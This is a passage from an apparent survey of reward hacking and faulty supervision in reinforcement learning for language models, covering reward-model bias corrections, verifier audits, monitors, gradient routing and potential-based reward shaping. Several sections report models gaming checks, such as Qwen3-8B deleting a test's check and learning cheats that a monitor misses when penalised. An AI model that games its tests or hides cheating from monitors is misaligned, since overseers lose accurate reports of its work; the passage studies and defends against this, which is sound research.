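| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| RLOO, retraining only the scoring layer | 31.0% |
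| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| RLOO with R2M, hidden states replaced by noise | 25.4% |

In a separate summarisation test, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% before training to 77.4% or 78.6% afterwards, depending on the agent.

The comparison with noise suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. But the training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if it ranks a padded answer highest, the update reinforces that ranking. Better accuracy on held-out pairs does not rule this out, since those pairs may contain few padded answers.

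### Trusting only updates that are hard to reverse

A designer can also give less weight to individual scores without changing the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, which would also reverse the direction of the update.

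Many reward models turn an answer into a list of features, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. An answer's advantage within its group is then the same weighted sum applied to h − h̄, where h̄ is the group's average. Changing the weights by a total distance ε can change the advantage by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that reverses the sign is therefore

Δ = |advantage| / length of (h − h̄)

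Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of +0.5, but one lies at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the other at a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to +0.3 and the second becomes −0.5, so training makes the second answer less likely. They choose ε to reverse the sign of a fixed share of the advantages in each batch, 40% in one set of runs.

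They compared the method with several others, again using a stronger model as the true judge. One, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), estimates uncertainty from a single reward model to avoid training and running an ensemble. Another, BSPO, changes how the reward model is trained. The table shows how often the trained model's answers were judged better than human-written references on summarisation, and better than answers from a reference set on AlpacaFarm.

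| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, no extra protection | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| Single-model uncertainty | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
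| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six setups tested, and BSPO had the highest in the sixth, summarisation with Qwen2.5 1.5B. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest with small reward models and little preference data. In summarisation with Qwen2.5 3B, its advantage was within the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues used the true judge to choose every method's settings, so a designer without such a judge might do worse with any of them.

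The ensemble did worse than unprotected training on all three summarisation tasks in the table, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results. It had three members instead of five, and each was smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable. But using larger members did not fix this on Pythia 1B, so the benefit of an ensemble seems to depend on the task and models.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, true performance collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO. At 0.01, the true reward under Dr. GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, but this peak was lower than the true reward SignCert-PO reached by the end of training, so even perfect early stopping would not have closed the gap.

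The method adds almost no training time, but it does not detect a wrong score that a small change in the weights would not reverse. If a reward model strongly favours lists, an answer full of lists can have a large Δ, and its score then counts almost in full.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A designer who notices such a bias may subtract it from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can redirect optimisation towards another bias. Suppose a padded answer scores 3, an overconfident answer scores 2 and a good answer scores 1, and all three are equally likely before training. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.25, the trained policy gives the padded answer 98% of the time. If the designer lowers the padded answer's score to 0, the trained policy instead gives the overconfident answer 98% of the time.

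Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this in May 2026 by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a penalty on length:

new score = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
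| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate, and the model's stated confidence predicted correctness less well. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the damage would not have been visible from that test alone. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already tends to get lower scores from reward models. The experiment covers one agent and one reward model, and it does not separate the effect of lost hedges from other effects of brevity on accuracy.

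They also prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers cannot detect the problem, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. In the proof, four starting policies share the same reward model, correction and test collection, so every test gives the same result for all four. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first case. In the second, the true reward rises but a different bias also grows. In the third, the correction substitutes a new bias without raising the true reward, and in the fourth it overcorrects and lowers the true reward. The outcome depends on which answers the trained policy gives, and the fixed collection does not contain that information.

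Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, none of which reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve show that true performance improved after optimisation but don't report what happened to the other biases. In a re-test of one published method, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But with one reward model, accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 3.6 points when the corrected scores were used to choose the answers.

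Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a corrected reward model by optimising against it, with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and examining the resulting answers. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) as well as correctness. They should also use at least two starting policies from different model families, and report whether the correction changed the scale of the scores, because a change in scale alters the effect of the KL penalty. The test can still miss a bias that nobody measures, and checking correctness requires a source of judgement other than the reward model.

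## Checking the supervisor with occasional trusted feedback

In general, a verifier's verdicts do not reveal which of its accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. To find those errors, a designer needs trusted feedback from another source, such as a person who checks a sample of answers.

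### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose a model has to write a program that rounds numbers to the nearest whole number, and the tests cover only 1.2 and 3.7. Program A rounds 2.5 up to 3, and program B rounds it to the nearest even number, 2. Both programs pass, but B is wrong if the designer wants halves rounded up, and A is wrong if the designer wants them rounded to the nearest even number.

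Given the same starting weights and random draws, the model writes the same programs in both worlds, receives the same rewards from the tests, and so changes its weights in the same way at every step. If it ends up writing A 20% of the time and B 80%, its average reward is 1 in both worlds, but its true success rate is 20% in the first and 80% in the second. Even a monitor that sees every answer, reward and gradient cannot tell the two worlds apart. The house robot had the same problem when its readings from the shower and the kitchen fitted two opposite truths.

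Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not solve the problem. Moya and colleagues show that for any monitor and any accepted answer, there is a world consistent with the rewards in which the monitor's label is wrong at least half the time. They also show that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers, because an update that replaces answer B with answer A helps in one such world and does damage in another. KL penalties and similar restraints use no information about correctness, so this limit applies to them too.

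Moya and colleagues ran a small simulation under two versions of the truth, swapping which accepted answers counted as right. They also tested a penalty on steep reward gradients. Without the penalty, training always reduced errors and preserved right answers under the first version, but never under the second. With the strongest penalty, it never did so under the first version and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second.

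The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every compatible world, but outside knowledge can exclude some of those worlds. For example, if the request states how to round halves, a reader who understands it knows which program is wrong. That reader is supplying information about correctness that the tests did not provide.

Left alone, the accepted errors can spread. Take the simplest case, with one right answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable weight. If p is the total probability of the two accepted answers, exact gradient training gives

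rate of change of log(P(error) / P(right)) = (1 − p) · (P(error) − P(right))

When the supervisor accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, both earn a reward of 1. Whichever is more common then increases its lead, and if that is the wrong answer, the reward does nothing to bring the right one back.

### A correction from audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really right. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust the training update. Let g be the direction in which the weights must move to raise the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. Ordinary training follows g. The corrected update is

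g − λh⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g·h / |g|²) g

Here h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is at right angles to g, acceptance keeps rising at the same rate for the moment. Every accepted answer is either right or an error, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors goes to right answers. Accepted errors fall, and right answers rise, if

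λ|h⊥|² > g·h

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases accepted errors. Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.3, 0.4). Then g·h is 0.3 and |h⊥|² is 0.16, so λ must exceed about 1.9 for accepted errors to shrink. At λ = 1, they still grow at a rate of 0.14. At λ = 3, they shrink at a rate of 0.18 while right answers grow at 1.18. If h pointed along g, the correction would be zero for every λ.

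The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the model's errors, or if the audited errors at least push the update in the same direction as the rest. A designer can audit a random share of accepted answers and divide each result by that share, which gives the right h on average but a noisier one in any single batch. The argument also requires a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Otherwise, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, because the model may lose correct answers that the verifier rejects faster than it gains correct answers that the verifier accepts.

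To test the correction on a language model, Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B replace six digits with pairs of digits from a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair and mistakes before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model had first trained on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The results table shows test results after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs.

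| Training | Accepted answers audited | Right | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Corrected with h⊥ | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Corrected with h⊥ | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Corrected with h | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Corrected with h | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Subtracting all of h worked at least as well in the end, but the version with h⊥ improved faster. After five rounds, it got 85.0% right on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for subtracting all of h.

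The runs that audited a quarter of accepted answers are more informative than those that audited all of them, because full auditing amounts to replacing the verifier. With every accepted answer audited and λ = 1, subtracting h gives g − h, the same update a perfect verifier would produce. Auditing a quarter took about 72 labels per run and lowered accuracy by only two points.

How few audits are enough probably depends on the task. All the errors in this task came from copying the hint, so the model could learn something about the rest from each audited error. In a simulation with a small neural network and a fixed set of audited answers, many errors remained when only a small fraction of answers was audited. The audits in all these experiments were also free of mistakes.

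### Reports from somewhere else

Trusted feedback can come from an imperfect judge. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn about a state's reward without being in that state. When the robot can learn about the shower's reward only by being in the shower, the fault that makes the shower attractive also corrupts all its evidence. If it can also learn about the shower while in the kitchen and the hall, the readings from those rooms can outweigh a corrupt one.

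Suppose at most one place is corrupt. The shower reports that its reward is 1, while the kitchen and the hall both report that the shower's reward is 0. At least two of the three reports must be correct, so the true reward is 0. With only two conflicting reports, the robot could not tell which was wrong. In general, if at most q places are corrupt, 2q + 1 reports from different places are enough, because at least q + 1 of them are correct. A single report from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors, is also enough.

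With five reports about every state, the agent could learn every true reward even if two states were corrupt. Without those reports, the two corrupt states could make it lose almost all of its reward.

Everitt and colleagues compared several ways of providing such evidence. They judged the safest to be learning values from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives evaluations for only part of its experience. Inferring a supervisor's goals from the supervisor's actions was more vulnerable. For example, an agent might consistently misread the supervisor's actions in one state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overrate that state.

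Voting works only if the reports' errors are independent. If readings from the kitchen, the hall and the shower all pass through one broken receiver, three reports are no better than one. Language-model judges have a milder form of this problem. Because the judges shared mistakes, a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### How often a trusted verifier has to step in

In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested how much trusted feedback is enough by alternating a perfect verifier with a faulty one that accepted any answer with a certain property. When the faulty verifier alone led to a plateau, using the perfect one in one step out of ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the faulty verifier alone led to collapse, using the perfect one in one step out of ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the perfect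 verifier in one step out of two.

Each step scored 256 answers, so a 500-step run uses 12,800 trusted verdicts on the lighter schedule and 64,000 on the heavier one. The heavier schedule still needs half as many trusted verdicts as using the perfect verifier throughout.

The difference arises because faulty steps barely change the model in a plateau, so they don't cancel the improvement from the occasional trusted step. Before a collapse, they make the model worse, and one trusted step has to undo the damage from nine faulty ones.

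Trusted steps are also much less effective after a collapse, because even with a perfect verifier the model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the four answers in a group are independent, about 38 of the 64 groups in a step are mixed at the start, when the model gets a fifth of the sums right. At an accuracy of 0.6%, only one or two are. Early checks therefore help more than the same number of late ones.

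In most of the rescued runs, the model learned to keep the trigger and also do the sum correctly, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so all the useful learning came from the trusted steps. A leftover "Certainly" is harmless, but a designer who looks only at accuracy could also miss a harmful leftover habit, such as editing tests.

### Rechecking only the rejections

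When a checker's main fault is rejecting correct answers, a designer can save effort by rechecking only the answers it rejects. *TinyV* does this by adding a small language model to a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 54.5 when wrong rejections were corrected and 51.8 when they were not.

This arrangement can lower the false negative rate but never the false positive rate, because each wrong answer gets a second chance to pass. Suppose the language-model verifier measured on MATH-500 rechecked the answers rejected by the rule-based checker from the same comparison. If their errors were independent, false negatives would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but false positives would rise from zero to 33.6%, and Youden's index would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. To improve the index, the second verifier would have to accept fewer than about 9% of the wrong answers it sees. It would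 also have to avoid accepting answers just because they contain stock phrases, since a model could learn to write wrong answers that the rules reject but the recheck accepts.

When a model rewards itself by treating its own most common answer as correct, trusted labels are useful mainly for detecting when those rewards become less accurate. In the run described earlier, the accuracy of such rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the measured reward kept rising. Checking 50 randomly chosen rewards at each point would give standard errors of about 0.06 and 0.07, small enough to detect that fall. But each label corrects the reward only on its own question, so training continues to reinforce the model's majority answer on every unlabelled question, even when that answer is wrong.

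### Why penalties can teach hidden cheating

GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, so taking away the reward for a cheat that a check catches raises the advantage of a cheat that it misses. Suppose a group contains a cheat that the check misses, a cheat that it catches and two honest attempts that fail. Removing the caught cheat's reward lowers the group's average, which leaves the missed cheat further above it.

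| Answer | No monitor | Penalise the caught cheat | Discard the caught cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cheat | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Caught cheat | +1.00 | −0.58 | – |
| Each failed attempt | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

The penalty here sets the reward to zero. Both responses strengthen the missed cheat, which is now the only successful answer in the group.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this in a number game in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Qwen3-8B received a list of whole numbers and a target, and had to write an expression that used each number once and equaled the target. It returned both a solution and the function that tested that solution, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor caught only tests rewritten to pass trivially and missed other tricks, such as deleting the check that each number appears once.

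At first the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts, including 1.6% in which it deleted the check. When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped writing trivial tests but learned to delete the check on about 26% of attempts. A developer with only this monitor would have seen no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Discarding the flagged answers had a similar result in six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small undeserved bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught every such word except "indeed", and a model trained with penalties came to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, whether flagged answers were penalised or discarded, the models still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor missed.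 A monitor that works well at the start of training can therefore fail later, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in their shorter account, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

The designer can also roll the model back to a version saved before the cheating began. This removes any habits learned since then, including those the monitor missed, but also discards any real progress. After a collapse, a rollback may be the only practical choice, because the model then produces few right answers for even a perfect verifier to reward. The designer needs audits to find out when the cheating began, since a monitor with a blind spot may detect it late or never. The designer also needs to repair the verifier before resuming training, because the restored model will have much the same tendencies as before and could learn to exploit the same flaw again.

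### Confining the damage to removable parts

Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights an answer may alter. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer. The "retain" set is meant to hold the skills worth keeping and the "forget" set the cheating. Training then works as follows:

- The model answers with both sets switched on.
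- An unflagged answer updates both sets.
- A flagged answer updates only the forget set, with twice the usual strength.
- In separate "anchor" steps, the model practises with only the retain set switched on, in a setting where it cannot cheat.
- After training, the developers delete the forget set.

Training still rewards cheating that the monitor catches, so the model has no incentive to switch to a kind that the monitor misses. In the group of four above, GRAFT gives both cheats the same advantage, +1.33.

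In the number game, the model wrote trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts while both sets were active. Deleting the forget set reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When Ward and colleagues ignored the monitor's labels, let every answer update both sets and then deleted one, the model solved about as many problems but still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts.

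Undetected cheats never became common in this game, probably because the model was already earning full rewards from detected ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of the simpler tasks the model used undetected cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget set still suppressed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set learned a general tendency to cheat, which left less for the retain set to learn, but they call their evidence for this limited.

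Another experiment tested the idea without reinforcement learning, by training a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods rarely cheated and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

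GRAFT often learns the intended task less well than training with a penalty. Unflagged answers update both sets, so useful skills can end up in the forget set, and the developers then delete them along with the cheating. If the full model starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest answers to learn from. Leaving out the anchor steps made no significant difference in the number game, but it cut performance to near zero in two of the six simpler tasks. Ward and colleagues found no suitable cheat-free setting for those six tasks, so their anchor steps used the original task with a penalty on flagged answers.

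The reinforcement learning tests used simple programmed monitors instead of language-model judges, in tasks chosen because penalties were known to fail there. They show that an agent can learn to hide its cheating when it is penalized, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

GRAFT also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the cheating. The LessWrong post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without labels by biasing one removable set of weights towards cheating before training starts. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods with labelled examples came close to eliminating it. According to the post's title, the approach does not yet work in realistic conditions.

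## Shaping rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Trusted checks can correct a supervisor's errors, but someone has to supply them. When the environment gives a task reward, a designer can instead turn the supervisor's advice into a shaping reward that cannot change which policy is best, however wrong the advice is. The method grew out of a failed bicycle experiment.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

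Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of positions. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If a step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together gain 1 point, so without discounting an agent can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. If each step back also loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus or penalty.

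### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the task reward the bonus

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The theorem states that any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and vice versa, whatever the potentials are. To prove it, let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total of its bonuses is

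(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus cannot change the ranking of the policies.

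The same argument works from any later state. The bonus lowers the value of a state s and the expected return of every action there by Φ(s), so the advantages stay the same. Klassen notes that these identities hold for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, could make a worse policy look best in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some other bonuses are still safe, but only under further assumptions about the task or the bonus.

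### A dead end rated too highly

Suppose a supervisor wrongly gives a dead end a potential of 10 and the agent's starting state a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, entering the dead end gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and returning to the start gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and the round trip adds exactly 0 to the agent's return. The table compares this with a plain bonus of 10 for each entry.

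| What the agent does | Plain bonus | Bonus from the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Goes in and out for ever | 53 | 0 |
| Goes in and stays for ever | 10 | 0 |
| Goes in, which ends the episode | 10 | 9 |

An agent that stays in the dead end receives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, and these penalties eventually cancel the 9 it received for entering.

The guarantee fails in the last row. The agent never leaves the state where the episode ends, so that state's potential is never subtracted and the return keeps the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T). The stairwell in the robot's corridor is one such state. If it has a potential of 10 and the other cells have 0, walking from the middle cell to the stairwell is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and walking to the goal is worth only 0.9, so the best policy is now to fall down the stairs.

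The standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, including the goal, even though the goal deserves a high rating. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that learners can otherwise converge to a different solution. If the potential is learned, the designer has to set it to zero explicitly in final states, because a trained network may not output zero there. Episodes that stop at a time limit can have the same problem, because they can also end in a state with a nonzero potential.

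### What a wrong potential still costs

The theorem says which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a potential has the same effect as a set of starting estimates. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) of an action's value by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

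where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Compare an agent that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with each estimate higher by Φ(s). The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's error. The higher estimates add γΦ(s′) and subtract Φ(s) in the second agent's error, which comes to the same thing. After the same experience, both agents have therefore changed their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that their choices depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, as they do in most common methods.

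A potential of 10 on a worthless dead end is thus a false belief that the agent has to unlearn. Suppose the dead end is a side room off the middle of the robot's corridor, and the robot, whose learning rate is 0.1, moves back and forth between the two. Walking to the goal from the middle of the corridor is worth 0.9. The robot's estimate for entering the room starts at 0, climbs to about 4.2, and falls below 0.9 only after nearly 170 round trips. Until then, a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will keep returning to the room, even if it has found the goal in the meantime.

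Ratings that are too low can do more damage. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal and its starting estimates are below the true values, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries each overrated option and moves on when it turns out worse than estimated.

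The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Klassen explains that shaping with this potential makes every state's value under that policy zero, so the agent has little left to learn about the distant future. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential in a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and moved in the chosen direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), well-chosen potentials of this kind made training in grid worlds much more efficient.

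A designer can also learn the potential from demonstrations. In *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) trained a network to predict the value of each frame in recordings of experts, without knowing which actions the experts took. The last frame gets a value of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. They tried using these values directly as the agent's estimates of future return, but pointed out that a wrong value could then trap the agent in a poor spot. As a safer alternative, they used the values as a potential. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, agents using either method learned much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

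With neural networks, the choice of potential can affect learning in ways the theory leaves out. Adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it had a measurable effect on learning. Wiewiora's result suggests this happens because the constant makes the agent's starting estimates more optimistic or pessimistic.

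Potential-based shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO, where each answer gets a single score. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, the bonuses for any answer add up to −Φ(question). This sum is the same for every answer in the group, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean score. A process reward model's scores could serve as potentials for partial solutions, but they would affect training only if the method estimated a separate advantage for each step.

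### Potentials that change during training

A supervisor may revise its ratings while the agent is learning. Suppose the robot enters the side room when its potential is 10, and the supervisor corrects the potential to 0 before the robot leaves. If the software uses the new rating to calculate the penalty for leaving, the penalty is 0 and the robot keeps the reward of 9 it received on entering. If the supervisor kept changing the rating, the robot could collect reward by repeatedly entering and leaving the room, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

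Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to keep the guarantee. The bonus for a step at time t is

F = γΦ_{t+1}(next state) − Φ_t(state)

where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state. The robot then pays for leaving at the old rating of 10, and the sum cancels as before. As with fixed potentials, the proof requires bounded potentials in endless tasks and a fixed final potential, normally zero, in tasks that end.

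Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which makes it easy to mix up old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the software recalculates the potential of the next state but keeps the old one for the state before it, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the bonus has the correct form, but every later change to the potential also changes the rewards the agent is trying to fit. The theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns when its rewards change in this way.

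Bahrpeyma also warns that the guarantee does not automatically carry over to the original task when the potential is calculated from the agent's own value estimates or stored experience. The guarantee applies instead to an enlarged problem whose states include everything the potential depends on.

### Turning any advice into a potential

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert such advice into a potential during training. The agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the advice with its sign reversed. Once this function settles, it satisfies on average

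Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. The agent receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as its bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this leaves the best policy unchanged if Φ starts at zero everywhere.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the claim is wrong. When the bonuses cancel, the remaining term is the potential at the moment the agent acts, not its initial value of zero. Because this potential depends on the action, it can change which action looks best. Rearranging the equation above shows that the settled bonus equals the advice itself. If the advice came from the rule that mixed up left and right in the corridor, the robot could again end up pacing for reward.

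The original experiments did not reveal the flaw because they used only good advice. In one, an agent crossed a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, with advice that favoured moving right or down. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning in this grid. They also derived a correction that leaves the best policy unchanged, but good advice no longer sped up learning when they applied it.

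Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns one value function, Q, from the task reward and another, Φ, from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. Suppose the robot in the middle cell has learned the task values, 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, while mistaken advice favours left by 0.5. The robot steps left at first, but steps right once ξ falls below about 0.34. After ξ reaches zero, the advice has no further effect on the robot's choices. In experiments, agents trained this way found the best policy despite misleading advice and learned faster with useful advice.

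The fixed schedule is a weakness because it takes no account of how well the advice is working. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an agent may waste effort on bad advice before the weight falls, and may lose good advice too soon.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Another way to protect the goal is to give the agent bonuses during an attempt and subtract them at the end. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow written instructions in a simulated grid world. For example, an agent told to put the red ball next to the green key gets a bonus for first going to the red ball. One classifier, trained in advance on examples, detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction like this. Another learns during training which simple instructions help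 with the main task, based on what successful attempts have in common.

The second classifier begins by treating every simple instruction as relevant, so many of its early bonuses are undeserved. Two rules limit the damage. Each simple instruction earns its bonus only once per attempt, so the agent cannot collect more by repeating it. When the agent completes the main task, the software subtracts all the bonuses from the final reward, adjusted for discounting. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 at step 3 leads to a deduction of 0.1 / 0.9², or about 0.123, for a success at step 5. The two amounts are equal when discounted to the start, so a successful attempt earns only the task reward.

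An agent keeps its bonuses even when an attempt fails, so they must add up to less than the discounted reward for success. Otherwise, the agent may do better by failing. Mirchandani and colleagues report that their agents needed substantially less experience than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or an earlier method of language-based shaping.

Bahrpeyma describes a more flexible correction, published by Forbes and colleagues in 2025. It adjusts a bonus whenever, by the agent's estimates, the bonus would change which actions look best. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, this preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than training without bonuses. The guarantee assumes that training settles only on stable policies, and in practice the accuracy of the agent's estimates limits how well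 the correction works.

### A language model as the source of the potential

A language model can rate states for which nobody has written a potential, but it makes mistakes. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, designed a reward that shrinks when the model's answers are inconsistent. They sampled pairs of consecutive states and asked a language model whether moving from the first to the second was a good step. They then fitted a score σ(s) to the answers, using the same rule that turns human preferences into a reward model, and rewarded the agent with

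r = σ(current state) − σ(previous state)

If a share c of the answers rank the later state higher, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is log(c / (1 − c)). A share of 90% gives a reward of 2.2, 60% gives 0.41, and an even split gives 0. When the language model is guessing, the agent therefore gets a reward close to 0. But if 90% of the answers wrongly rank the later state higher, the agent gets 2.2 for a bad step. The reward measures how consistent the answers are, which reflects their accuracy only when the errors are random.

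Lin and colleagues tested four language models in grid worlds where the agent had to reach a goal, sometimes by finding keys and unlocking doors. The table shows the share of 1,000 pairs of states that the models ranked correctly, followed by the accuracy of the scores fitted to their answers.

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
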